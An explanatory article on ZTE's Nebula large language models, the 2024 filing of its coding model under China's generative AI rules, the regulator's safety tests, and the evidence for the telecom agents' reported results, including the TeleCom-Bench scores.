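# ZTE's Nebula (星云) large language models and their filing with China's internet regulator

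## What are the Nebula models, and how has the family developed since 2023?

Nebula (星云, *xingyun*) is a family of large AI models that the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE has developed since 2023. It consists of a general-purpose model, a coding model, a telecom model for running telephone and data networks, and models for other industries. In August 2024 ZTE announced that the coding model had passed the filing procedure that Chinese regulators apply to public generative AI services. Most public information about the family comes from ZTE's annual reports, press releases and brochures, which give more detail about the models' uses than about how ZTE made them.

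ZTE was founded in 1985, is based in Shenzhen and is listed on the Shenzhen and Hong Kong stock exchanges. It mainly makes equipment for phone and broadband networks, including base stations, optical transmission gear, routers and home gateways. It also makes servers and phones. In its 2026 brochure for large enterprises, *筑路数字经济 共赢数智未来*, ZTE says its business reaches more than 160 countries. Its 2025 revenue was 133.9 billion yuan, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Telephone companies accounted for 46.9% of that, governments and businesses for 27.8% and consumers for the rest, according to *云网融合创新路 数智一体新交通*, a 2026 brochure for transport customers. ZTE became widely known abroad in April 2018, when the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying it because it had broken a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. The ban halted most of ZTE's business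 until Washington lifted it that July.

ZTE's publications about Nebula often refer to base models, domain models and agents. A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and can then answer questions, summarise documents or write code. What it learns is stored in numerical settings called parameters, and developers state a model's size by counting them, so "80B" means 80 billion parameters. A base model is trained on broad material, not for one particular job. Developers make a domain model by training a base model further on texts and tasks from one field, such as fault reports from mobile networks, which teaches it vocabulary and facts that general text covers thinly. An agent is a program that uses a language model to plan the steps of a task and call other software to carry them out. A network agent might read an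 alarm, look up the history of the faulty part and open a repair order.

### The "1+N+X" scheme

*ZTE AI Full-Stack Intelligent Computing Solution*, which Wang and Lu (2024) wrote on the company's behalf, describes how ZTE arranges its models in three layers, labelled "1+N+X". The "1" is the Nebula base model, a series that includes language models and "multi-mode" models, which handle several kinds of input such as text, images and sound. The "N" is the domain models, which ZTE makes from the base model through what Wang and Lu call incremental pre-training on a field's know-how. The "X" is the applications that customers and employees use.

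ZTE's work on coding uses all three layers. ZTE trains the base model further on software development to produce a coding model, which its English documents usually call the "R&D large model", a literal rendering of the Chinese 研发大模型. ZTE then builds a development assistant on this model. Engineers can use the assistant to analyse a customer's requirements, design the product, write and test the code, release a version and draft the documentation. Wang and Lu describe this sequence but do not give the size of the base model or the amount and origin of the code that ZTE added to it.

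A network model follows the same pattern, with software robots built on it that help maintenance staff find faults. Other products fit less neatly. Wang and Lu describe ZTE's filter for fraudulent text messages, released in 2023, as based on "the AI language model", with no domain model clearly in between. The scheme is probably best read as a way of presenting the product range, and only loosely as a description of how ZTE built each product.

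### From the first models to the 2025 annual report

Wang and Lu date ZTE's use of AI models in its own software development to 2022. ZTE first gave a full-year account of a model family in its 2023 annual report, which the board approved on 8 March 2024. ZTE (2024) listed a base model and models for R&D efficiency, telecommunications and industries. ZTE said operators had "partially applied" the telecom model in their networks, and the industry model was at the pilot stage in urban governance and business parks. Version 2.0 of the base model was "already under iteration", and ZTE expected to move both its internal and its commercial models to it during 2024.

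The only apparent reference to Nebula in the English text of that report is the phrase "star cloud industrial large-scale model". "Star cloud" is a character-by-character translation of 星云, so this is almost certainly the Nebula industrial model. ZTE also reported two narrower models for its phones that year, one for photography and one for gaming, but did not call either one Nebula.

ZTE began using the Nebula name prominently in 2024. On 1 July, in Shanghai, ZTE (2024) launched the Nebula Telecom Large Model as a series comprising the model, an "agents factory" for building agents and a set of applications. The coding model's filing followed in August. In its *Annual Report 2024*, ZTE referred to "the proprietary ZTE Nebula Large Models" and gave sizes for the first time: language models from 2B to 80B, alongside visual and multimodal models. ZTE said it wanted to cover everything from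 handsets to central data centres, and a model with 2 billion parameters can run on a phone while one with 80 billion needs a server. ZTE also dropped the tentative wording of the year before and named a factory in Nanjing and a port terminal near Suzhou where it had deployed the industrial models or applications.

In 2025 ZTE's emphasis moved from models to agents. In its results for the first half of the year, ZTE listed a "Nebula foundation model" and an "AI agent factory" among the software it supplies with its servers. In September, *Nebula Telecom Large Model Opens a New Chapter in High-Level Autonomous Networks*, by ZTE senior vice-president Zhang Wanchun (2025), tied the "self-developed" telecom model to a future of "Agentic Operation", in which agents do much of the work of running a network. In the annual report for 2025, the heading that had been "Large model" for two years became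 "Large model and AI agents", and ZTE described the telecom agents as moving "from an auxiliary aid for analysis to autonomous decision-making". The report also covered Co-Sight, a platform on which companies assemble agents from ready-made functions, which ZTE offers in open-source and commercial versions.

In the same report, ZTE presented its offer to industry under a new formula, "1+3+N", which stands for one computing base, three capabilities of a software centre and N agents for particular situations. Unlike "1+N+X", it has no separate number for the language model, but it describes a whole package for customers and so does not formally replace the earlier formula.

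The annual reports don't make clear how much the models themselves changed. The 2025 report describes the base model in almost the same words as the 2024 report, including the range of 2B to 80B, and neither description includes the version number 2.0 from the 2023 report. ZTE may have replaced the base model several times in those two years or left it unchanged.

### The variants and what ZTE discloses about them

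The table is based on ZTE's annual reports for 2023 to 2025 and Wang and Lu's article, except for the telecom launch date, which comes from the press release. The English names need care because ZTE's translations of the same Chinese term vary between documents.

| Model | ZTE's English names | Size | Training data | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, language | "basic", "rudimentary" or "foundation" large model | 2B to 80B | "Vast training data", no details | Version 2.0 in development in March 2024, no release date |
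| General, visual and multimodal | "visual" and "multi-mode" large models | None given | None given | Multimodal models in ZTE's documents from May 2024, no release date |
| Coding | "R&D large model", "large model for improving R&D efficiency" | None given | Know-how of the field, no details | In the annual report of March 2024, filing announced August 2024 |
| Telecom | "communication large model", "Nebula Telecom Large Model" | None given | Network maintenance and service records, no amount | Launched 1 July 2024, in partial use earlier |
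| Industrial | "star cloud industrial large-scale model", "industrial large model" | None given | Sector knowledge, no details | In the annual report of March 2024, no release date |

ZTE has promoted the Nebula family for three years but gives only a single size range for its language models, from 2B to 80B parameters. It does not say how many models fall in that range, or which of them the coding and telecom models are based on.

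ZTE has been more open about some models that may or may not belong to the family. It released six models and five datasets for anyone to download at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to *中兴通讯一次开源11项核心成果 助力国家级AI平台启动* (2025), an article on the Chinese news site 环球网. The best documented of the six is a telecom model called NTele-R1-32B-V1. ZTE made it by further training a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, on 800 selected examples, half mathematics problems and half coding tasks. Two vision models in the same release, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, are based on Qwen2.5-VL, a model by the Chinese internet company Alibaba.

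环球网 nonetheless describes all six as self-developed (自研). For the telecom model in this release, that term covers further training on another developer's base model. This matters for reading ZTE's other claims because ZTE and its executives use the same word for Nebula. Wang and Lu make the stronger claim that ZTE "independently develops" the Nebula base series, but ZTE has not published details like those for NTele-R1 that would let a reader check this. ZTE also openly builds on other companies' models for some customers. According to its 2025 annual report, it built a smelting-industry model on DeepSeek with the Yunnan Shenhuo group.

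### Other ZTE products called Nebula

ZTE also uses the name Nebula for several things that are not language models. Digital Nebula (数字星云) causes the most confusion. It is a software architecture that ZTE and its partners use to build digital systems for factories, ports or city governments. It was already at version 2.0 in 2023, and ZTE launched version 3.0 in 2024. The two names are easy to tell apart in Chinese, and ZTE lists 数字星云 and 星云大模型 (the Nebula large model) as separate products in the 2025 edition of its transport brochure, also titled *云网融合创新路 数智一体新交通*.

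ZTE described its telecom model as based on the "ZTE Digital Nebula" architecture in the copy of the launch release carried by the trade site Mobile World Live. By 2025 Digital Nebula had gained tools for preparing training text, training models and building agents, so ZTE now uses the architecture partly to develop models.

Three more products share the name:

- The "Nebula intelligent computing solution" of May 2024 is a package for data centres that runs from servers up to applications. The Nebula models are one layer of it.
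- The "nebula intelligent computing network" is a line of switches that connect the processors in such a data centre.
- Nebula AIOS is the operating system of ZTE's phones. ZTE renamed it from MyOS in 2024 and described the new version as based on the Nebula large model.

A mention of "ZTE Nebula" in a news story can therefore refer to a piece of networking hardware.

### The name in 2026, and Co-Claw

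ZTE was still using the Nebula name in 2026, and the annual report published that March contains the phrase "ZTE Nebula Large Models". ZTE's product page *Wireless Single-Domain Autonomous Network*, which was online in June, offers operators a system that combines the Nebula Telecom Large Model with a computing unit for base stations. On 25 June 2026, ZTE (2026) and the operator China Mobile presented a new model without Nebula in its title, the "Network Graph Model", which joins a language model to a structured map of relationships within a network and helps engineers trace a fault to its cause.

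ZTE's brochures for large enterprises show a change in what it sells to businesses. The contents page of the 2025 edition, *筑路数字经济 共赢数智未来*, lists a Nebula industry model (星云行业大模型方案) among the company's solutions. The contents page of the 2026 edition lists no Nebula model, but instead lists an agent platform called Co-Claw, an agent for office work and an agent for software development.

Co-Claw is ZTE's version of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that carries out tasks on a user's computer. ZTE announced the enterprise edition on 2 February 2026. In examples that 心月 (2026) reported for the news site Huanqiu, a developer types a request in ordinary language and Co-Claw enters the new requirement, tracks the defect or starts the software build, with no forms to fill in. A sales manager can ask it to extract the main clauses of a contract and flag compliance risks. ZTE's additions largely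 concern control and computing needs. In *AI+数据 双轮驱动*, a 2026 brochure for the finance industry, the company promises to review the agent's add-on "skills" from development through to use, and claims that Co-Claw needs a fifth of the computing power of the open-source version.

This does not mean that ZTE withdrew the Nebula models. A contents page lists what a sales department wants buyers to see first, which in 2026 was agents. Agents also need a language model, so a company can sell more of them and still use its models just as much. In its 2026 transport brochure, ZTE still credits a "coding large model" (编程大模型) with helping its own programmers. The glossary of ZTE's *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026) defines Co-Claw by its descent from OpenClaw without naming a language model, so Co-Claw could run on Nebula, another company's model, or whichever model the customer prefers.

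## What did ZTE file with the regulator, and what does a filing establish?

In early August 2024 ZTE announced that its coding model, 星云研发大模型, had passed the generative AI service filing in Guangdong, where the company has its headquarters. 环球网's report of the news gave no filing number, completion date or legal name for the company that filed. Those details remain unconfirmed. Readers can check them against the list of filed services on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator.

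The announcement covered only the coding model. 环球网 also described Nebula models used in telecommunications, industry and water management, but gave no evidence that the whole family had passed. It is unconfirmed whether ZTE has filed its general model or its telecom model, though its phone brand Nubia filed a separate model for phones in July 2026.

### Which services need a filing

The legal basis for the filing is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. Article 2 applies the rules to services that offer generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

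Article 17 adds a narrower test. A provider must carry out a safety assessment and make a filing if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", as 解石坡 and 赵攀 (2023) of the law firm Han Kun explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. This means a service, such as a chatbot open to anyone, that could shape what many people think or help them act together.

How these rules apply to a coding model depends on who uses it. Article 2 exempts a ZTE programmer's use of the model to write software for a ZTE base station. If ZTE let anyone in China sign up for the same model online, it would be offering a public service, and the question would then be whether a coding assistant can influence opinion. A model installed at a bank for the bank's own programmers is harder to classify, because the bank is an outside customer but the public doesn't use the model.

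### Filing, registration and algorithm filing

Article 17 mentions only a safety assessment and an "algorithm filing", a procedure from older rules on recommendation algorithms. In practice, regulators now run a separate filing for generative AI models. An undated guide from Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, explains the differences to companies in the city.

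| Procedure | What it covers | Main safety document | What the provider receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing (备案) | A generative AI service for the public | Safety assessment report | A filing number |
| Registration (登记) | A public service that calls an already filed model | No safety assessment report | A launch number |
| Algorithm filing (算法备案) | An algorithm that recommends, ranks or synthesises content online | Algorithm self-assessment report | A separate filing number |

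Registration is a simpler procedure than filing. For example, a travel company that sends its customers' questions to a filed model through a programming interface can register with its local internet office, because the model's developer has already been through the assessment.

Algorithm filing began in 2022. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 (2026), also of Han Kun, describe how it expanded from recommendation feeds and search rankings to "deep synthesis", the regulators' term for generated text, voices, images and virtual people. Since January 2023, the filing requirement has covered both companies that offer deep synthesis services and those that supply the technology for them. A company supplying a coding model to others could therefore have an algorithm filing as well as a model filing. 环球网 does not mention an algorithm filing for ZTE, and whether one exists is unconfirmed.

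Analysts use both sets of records to map the industry. In *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, Trivium China, a consultancy, compiled the CAC's algorithm records into a spreadsheet and treated them as close to a definitive list of China's public-facing generative algorithms. The records are less useful for following a model over time because, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, both registers list model families, not versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 therefore share an entry, and later updates mostly don't appear. An entry for ZTE's coding model would show that ZTE filed it in 2024, but probably not whether the model ZTE offers today is the one officials tested.

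### From the provincial office to the CAC

ZTE would have dealt first with Guangdong's provincial internet office. The Guangzhou guide describes six steps for a company there, and since the same provincial office handles Shenzhen, ZTE's route was probably much the same:

1. The company notifies the provincial office and obtains the filing form.
2. It prepares its documents according to the form and the assessment criteria.
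3. It assesses the model itself, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the model passes, the office forwards the case to the CAC. If it fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
6. The CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out a technical evaluation. It then issues a filing number or sends the company back to start a new filing.

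The CAC publishes the number. In its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the regulator tells providers to show the model's name and its filing or launch number prominently in the application or on its product page. Customers of a public ZTE coding service could look for the number there.

The phrase "Guangdong filing" leaves some doubt about whether ZTE had completed all these steps. The provincial office does not issue the final number under this procedure, so a company could announce success after step 5, before the CAC had decided. ZTE had probably finished, though. Guangdong's internet office publishes its own count of services that have "completed filing", so companies there have good reason to describe a completed national filing as a provincial one. The CAC's list would also settle this.

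According to the guide, a company describes how its algorithm works, what data it trained the model on and how it moderates content. It also submits its user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. If Guangdong asked for the same documents in 2024, officials there have much more information than ZTE has made public, including an account of the coding model's training data.

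The guide also calls for two kinds of test account, one with the company's added moderation and one without it. Testers can then compare the finished service with the model alone.

### What the tests measure

When ZTE filed, the technical requirements were set out in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the document on 29 February 2024, about five months before ZTE's announcement. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, described it as the standard for the safety assessment in Article 17, covering training data, the model and the provider's safety measures.

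The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China later issued a fuller national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology*, in April 2025, and it took effect that November. Huawei's cloud company, China Mobile and DeepSeek helped draft it, but ZTE did not. The standard's introduction lists filing and registration among the work it supports.

This standard and the October 2023 draft of the TC260 document, summarised in Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, both limit illegal or harmful material to 5% of any one source of training data. Both also list 31 safety risks, which range from subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The version in force in 2024 came between these two documents, so both figures very probably applied to ZTE.

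Under the national standard, a company checks each data source before and after collecting from it. Suppose a developer wants to train a coding model on posts from a programming forum. It samples 2,000 posts and finds illegal or harmful content in 90 of them. That is 4.5%, below the 5% limit, so it may collect the forum's posts. It then samples 2,000 of the collected posts and finds 110 bad ones, or 5.5%. It must now leave the entire forum out of the training data, including the harmless posts. If the second sample had also been below 5%, the developer would still have had to filter the posts before training, using methods such as keywords, an automatic classifier or human spot checks.

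The national standard also requires a developer using open-source training data to comply with the data's licence or obtain permission. This matters more to a coding model than to most, because much of the code available for training is open source. Developers must also check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can set off, and audit the software they use to build the model. The standard postdates ZTE's filing, so it is a guide to what a company faces now. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology question how far officials can enforce its stricter demands in such a competitive industry.

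The model passes the test of its answers if at least 90% of those sampled are free of all 31 risks. In a sample of 1,000, for example, that means at least 900 answers. Chance alone can move the result of a sample that size by about two percentage points either way, so a model near the pass mark might pass one week and fail the next.

The standard defines "model-generated content" as what the model produces before any further processing. A company therefore cannot reach the 90% mark by adding a strict word filter to a model that would otherwise fall short. This helps explain why Guangzhou asks in its guide for an account without the added moderation.

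The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal or harmful content, and it must answer all others, so it also cannot pass by refusing every doubtful question.

None of this measures whether the model can program. Developers must take technical steps to make answers more accurate and useful, but the standard's rules on output set a numerical pass mark only for safety. A model could do well on the 90% test even if its code didn't work.

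### Why file a coding tool?

ZTE didn't need a filing to use the model on its own software, because Article 2 exempts internal use. That leaves open why it went through months of paperwork and testing for a programming assistant.

ZTE most likely filed because it wanted to offer the model to outsiders. 环球网 described the model as a tool for developers in general and mentioned its benefits to enterprises. ZTE now sells a software development agent to large companies, although it does not link that product to Nebula. A filing would let ZTE open such a service to the public. It could also help business customers, because a customer that built its own public product on the filed model could use the lighter registration procedure.

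ZTE probably also filed partly out of caution, because a coding assistant contains a language model that can answer in ordinary prose, and a user can ask it about politics as easily as about Python. By the time ZTE filed, specialised business tools were already going through the same procedure as chatbots. An earlier batch of 14 approved models included several for particular industries, according to the South China Morning Post's *China approves 14 large language models and enterprise applications*. The companies in that batch included Frontis.AI, which planned to serve business clients, and ThreatBook, whose model deals with internet security.

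A filing also makes good publicity, as ZTE's announcement shows. In 环球网's account, ZTE gave no reason for filing, so these explanations are inferences.

The safeguards ZTE described fit a product for companies better than one for the public. 环球网 listed a whitelist, recognition of "code feature values", detection of sensitive words and a full audit system in the background. A whitelist admits only approved items, though ZTE did not say whether these are users, websites or pieces of code. Code feature recognition presumably compares code with known patterns, which could stop programmers from pasting in confidential source code or catch copied code in answers. Audit logs let a company see afterwards who asked for what. Only sensitive-word detection clearly addresses the content risks the regulator tests for.

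环球网 wrote that these measures protect the development process "in all respects". ZTE gave no figures to support this, such as how often the filter misses a sensitive term or blocks a harmless one. Programmers often use words like "kill" and "attack", so false alarms would disrupt their work.

### A notification or a licence?

The Chinese word for filing, 备案, means putting something on record. Algorithm filing is roughly a notification. The provider submits its details within ten working days of starting the service, so the service can be running before officials have read the filing.

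In model filing, by contrast, two levels of government test the model. Either can reject it, and the provider gets its number only after both are satisfied. Officials and journalists routinely describe the outcome as permission. TechNode's *China now has over 180 LLMs approved for general use* (2024), published in the month of ZTE's announcement, said the models had "received approval" to serve the public. Jiang, in *More than 600 million on mainland now use LLMs amid rapid growth*, wrote that regulators had given 188 models the green light. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) called a filed Mercedes-Benz assistant "approved for operation" after review by several national authorities.

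解石坡 and 赵攀 recount that on 31 July 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in China and told developers that they lacked the required licence. The operator cited the deep synthesis rules, so the removals are not direct evidence about model filing, but they do show that a missing government document could already keep an AI product off the market.

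A filing is in effect a licence to offer a public service, but ZTE's announcement presented it as something more. 环球网 reported that the filing marked renewed "authoritative recognition" from the industry and affirmed the model's technical strength. The recognition came from an internet regulator, which mainly checked whether the model's content was safe. The filing is also not evidence for the same article's claim that the model generates code at GPT-4's level.

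A filing also does not show that a company built its model from scratch. The Mercedes-Benz assistant passed even though it uses Skylark, a model from Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok. ZTE calls the Nebula models self-developed, but the coding model's filing does not prove this.

Filings have also become common. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 64 filed services in December 2023, 188 in August 2024 and 302 in December 2024, according to Cui (2025) in *China Daily*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 by the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 it had reached 1,245, including 133 added in September and October, and another 955 applications had been registered. Yicai's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reported that Guangdong accounted for 266 by 24 November. ZTE's coding model was probably among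 the first 200 filed in the country, which was fairly early for a specialised business tool.

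## What do the models do, and how good is the evidence?

The main public evidence on how well ZTE's coding model works comes from figures in the announcement of its filing. According to 环球网, ZTE said in August 2024 that the model covered more than 30 scenarios, from requirements and design to programming and testing, and handled several mainstream programming languages. ZTE also claimed that the model generated code at GPT-4's level, and that it made coding 30% more efficient and development as a whole 10% more efficient.

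### The coding model's 30% and 10%

The gap between the two percentages is normal, because writing code is only part of a software project. Suppose a new feature takes 100 hours, of which 33 are spent on coding and 67 on requirements, design, testing and release. If the model cuts coding time by 30%, it saves about 10 hours, or 10% of the total. Even a model that wrote the code instantly could save only 33 hours.

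ZTE's figures are therefore consistent if coding takes about a third of the time and the model saves nothing elsewhere. The second condition is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model also helps with requirements, design and testing. If coding took only 20 hours of a 100-hour project, the model would save 6 hours there and would need to save another 4 in the remaining 80 to match ZTE's overall figure.

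ZTE gave no baseline or method for either figure. "Efficiency" could mean hours worked, tasks finished or lines of code written, and a model can easily increase the amount of code without making anyone more productive. There is no known later measurement to compare with the 2024 figures.

The comparison with GPT-4 is vague too. ZTE named neither the test nor the version of GPT-4, and OpenAI had released several by then. GPT-4, which dates from March 2023, was a respectable standard in mid-2024, but leading models now write code far better. ZTE also claimed a marked lead in the accuracy and coverage of unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of code. Coverage is the share of the code that the tests run, so high coverage doesn't guarantee that they catch mistakes.

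ZTE is the only source for these claims. No customer is known to have published results for the coding model, and no outside group has tested it.

### How the telecom model works

ZTE has given more detail about its telecom model, which its white paper on autonomous networks (ZTE, 2026) describes as a system of several parts, "not as a standalone foundation model". One part is NTele, a language model that interprets requests, reasons about faults and plans what to do. ZTE trains it on operators' fault records and maintenance procedures, along with data from simulations. A smaller "structured" model handles the logs and signalling records that network equipment produces constantly. It is light enough to run near the equipment and respond within milliseconds.

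*ZTE's Nebula Telecom Large Model* (Zheng, Wang and Fan, 2025) describes two stages of training for reasoning. ZTE first generates worked examples, has people proofread them, and trains the model on them. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

When a fault occurs, the model suggests possible causes, checks them against a knowledge graph (a database of how equipment, alarms and known faults relate to one another), and then revises them. Zhang credits the combination of telecom training, knowledge graphs and simulation with reducing false outputs, but gives no error rate before or after.

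Engineers build applications on Co-Sight, ZTE's agent-building platform, by combining the models with instructions, reference material and software tools. ZTE calls these applications "Copilots" if they assist a person and "Experts" if they complete the analysis of certain faults on their own.

The language model in this system is replaceable. Zheng and colleagues write that operators can swap in DeepSeek without changing the applications, and a diagram in the white paper places Qwen, DeepSeek and ChatGPT beside Nebula. A good result at an operator is therefore evidence for the whole system, but not necessarily for a model that ZTE trained. The NTele inside Nebula may itself be a further-trained DeepSeek model, like ZTE's open NTele-R1 model of 2025, but ZTE does not say whether it is.

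In an earlier white paper, in Chinese, ZTE reported the effect of telecom training alone: further training raised a general model's accuracy on telecom tasks by 6%. This gain is modest, so the knowledge graph and the tools may account for much of any advantage the system has.

### One fault, from alarm to repair

If the optical fibre between a base station's processing unit and its antenna breaks, for example, the optical module at one end detects the loss of light and raises an alarm. A troubleshooting agent reads the alarm and remotely starts a test in the same module, which sends light down the fibre and uses the reflections to locate the break. The agent compares the result with a map of the link, identifies the cause and adds it to the repair order. A technician still has to drive out and mend the fibre, but nobody has to make a separate trip to diagnose the fault.

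Other faults need only a changed setting. For these, the agent can write a plan and test it on a digital twin, a software copy of the network, before applying it to the real one. ZTE says that high-risk operations, such as changing settings in bulk across several parts of the network, trigger a manual review. The software can make other changes on its own, so the network's autonomy depends largely on how many changes its operator classes as high-risk.

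### Results at operators

Most of the reported deployments are at China Mobile, the country's largest operator. *End-to-End Automation of Networks Operations* (2025), from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, covers five events where China Mobile used ZTE's agents to keep the network running under heavy load. The case study is not an independent evaluation. It quotes two ZTE managers and nobody from China Mobile, and GSMA disclaims responsibility for its accuracy.

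GSMA Foundry's *Faster Troubleshooting for Transport Networks* describes a system that ZTE and China Mobile Zhejiang deployed in summer 2024 for the network that links base stations to the core. It can resolve configuration faults automatically, and it sends repair instructions to field engineers' phones when equipment fails. The trade magazine Pipeline published an account of another China Mobile system, which analyses customer complaints in Jiangsu.

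| Operator and place | Date | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile, World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | By January 2025 | Fivefold efficiency, 100% connection ratio | GSMA, figures from ZTE |
| China Mobile, tennis event, Anhui | By January 2025 | Maintenance workload down 83% | GSMA |
| China Mobile, Zhejiang | Summer 2024 | Diagnosis from about 30 minutes to under 5, full repair in under 100 | GSMA Foundry |
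| Unnamed Chinese operator | Around 2024 | Diagnosis of switch faults from over 140 minutes to under 20 | ZTE |
| China Mobile, Jiangsu | 2025 | No figure known | Pipeline |
| China Mobile, two districts of Beijing | By 2026 | Root cause right in over 90% of cases, handling time down 10% | ZTE |
| Grameenphone, Bangladesh | By 2026 | Average repair time down 12.5%, outstanding repair orders down 3% | ZTE |
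| AIS, Thailand | By 2026 | No separate figure known | ZTE |

Some of these results probably overlap. When ZTE launched the telecom model in July 2024, it said an agent had cut the work of protecting a major event from six man-days to one. That is an 83% reduction, the same as in Anhui. The two GSMA case studies attribute their results to large language models but don't name Nebula, so the link to Nebula is inferred from how closely the systems match ZTE's descriptions elsewhere.

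The time saved on one step can be misleading. In Zhejiang, diagnosis time fell by at least 83%, but a full repair of 100 minutes is only 17% to 44% shorter than the previous two to three hours, because engineers still need time to do the work. The smaller gains in Beijing and Bangladesh are more useful to an operator deciding whether to buy, since they cover more of the job.

None of the reports describes a comparison group. An operator that installs new software may also replace equipment or reorganise its staff, and either could shorten repairs. The event results are even harder to interpret. GSMA reports a 10% rise in short-video traffic at events in Beijing and a 20% rise in network traffic in Shaanxi, but larger crowds could produce both increases.

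The closest thing to a customer report is a joint statement by China Mobile and ZTE from June 2026. It reported root-cause accuracy above 90% and a 20% cut in repair time, and gave a 2026 scale of 500,000 base stations. ZTE's white paper gives a figure of just over 30,000 base stations for the Beijing pilot. In Bangladesh, ZTE is both the supplier and one of the users, because it runs Grameenphone's network maintenance under contract, so it was probably measuring its own work there.

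In GSMA's case study, Hans Neff of ZTE says the event system is at "level 3.8" on the industry's scale of network autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 4, a network can manage itself in most circumstances. GSMA does not say who made the assessment.

### TeleCom-Bench

The most detailed test of language models on this kind of work also comes from inside ZTE. *TeleCom-Bench* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published in May, tested eight models on 22,678 questions in 12 sets. Six sets test knowledge, from radio theory to the contents of product manuals. The other six, with 5,236 questions in total, cover successive tasks in maintaining and tuning a live network.

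Two of the eight models were American, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5. The other six were Chinese: Kimi K2, Doubao-pro, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two sizes of Qwen3 (32B and 235B). The test did not include Nebula or any other model made for telecoms. ZTE had both the test and Nebula, so it could have published a score.

Models related to Nebula may nevertheless have helped write the answers in the six network sets. To build the sets, Xiao and colleagues let ZTE's agents work on commercial networks and recorded each step. They kept only the runs that measurably improved the network without setting off alarms, and senior engineers then corrected flaws in the reasoning. These runs are evidence that the agents can solve such problems, but they don't show how often, because the failed runs were excluded.

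The table gives the scores on the six network tasks. The last column is illustrative and not part of the benchmark. It multiplies together the scores of Doubao-pro, the best model at writing repair plans, to estimate how often the model would get every step right up to that point.

| Task | Lowest score | Highest score | Doubao-pro | Illustration: every step right so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise what the user wants | 92.7% | 94.5% | 93.4% | 93% |
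| Extract places, times and equipment | 81.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 93% |
| Verify the problem in network data | 13.0% | 81.9% | 80.5% | 75% |
| Choose and call software tools | 45.5% | 94.1% | 87.3% | 65% |
| Diagnose the root cause | 26.6% | 71.5% | 61.3% | 40% |
| Write a repair plan | 4.7% | 30.7% | 30.7% | 12% |

The illustration assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that a single error makes the whole job fail. In practice, a later check might catch an earlier mistake, and one misunderstanding might cause several errors at once. Even a much better model would make errors on many multi-step jobs. Xiao and colleagues put the accuracy needed for autonomous use at 95%, but a model that reached 95% on each of six steps would complete only about 74% of jobs without an error.

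Xiao and colleagues say in their summary that performance on repair plans falls to about 30%, but that is the best model's score. The average across the eight models is 14%.

Strict marking may explain part of this failure. The benchmark accepts a plan only if it exactly matches the reference answer in both content and format. In one example, a base station reports that a cell is out of service because its internal data resources have become fragmented. The reference answer is to clear the fragments, check whether the alarm has gone and then notify a person. Several models proposed the same cleanup and check but added steps or left out the notification. A technician could probably have used some of those plans. But software that executes plans automatically can tolerate less variation, so strict marking makes sense for a test of autonomy.

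ZTE's claim of more than 90% accuracy in finding root causes means little unless the operator also says which faults the figure covers and how many were routine. The detailed scores show how widely accuracy can vary, with Qwen3-235B scoring 99.5% on one set of diagnosis questions and 43.5% on another.

TeleCom-Bench is good evidence that an operator can't achieve the "autonomous decision-making" described in ZTE's annual report just by connecting a general model to its network. ZTE's system also has telecom training, a knowledge graph and a simulator, which may close much of the gap, but no published score measures how much. Until one is published, the results support using such agents to diagnose faults and suggest repairs, with an engineer approving anything that could cut off customers.

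### Smoke detection at Taicang Port

*AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a collection of projects published by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), includes a trial of ZTE's visual model and gives the number of cases. ITU names ZTE as the organisation behind the entry and lists the data as private, so this too is a company statement.

NebulaCV-grounding 2.0 finds objects in images. A user can describe the object in words or mark an example on a picture, which helps it find objects too rare to have many training images. ZTE trained it on more than 2 billion general samples and 60 million from industry.

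At Taicang, in Jiangsu province, the large model works with a smaller one near the cameras. The small model scans for smoke or flame and raises an immediate alert, which the large model then checks in the cloud. According to ITU, this check removes 92% of false alarms. The arrangement saves computing power, but if the large model receives only what the small one flags, it can't find smoke that the small one missed. It might also dismiss a real fire.

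ZTE tested the system on 65 videos, 30 with smoke and 35 without, filmed by day and night and in rain and fog. It reported accuracy above 90%, false alarms below 5% and missed detections below 1%.

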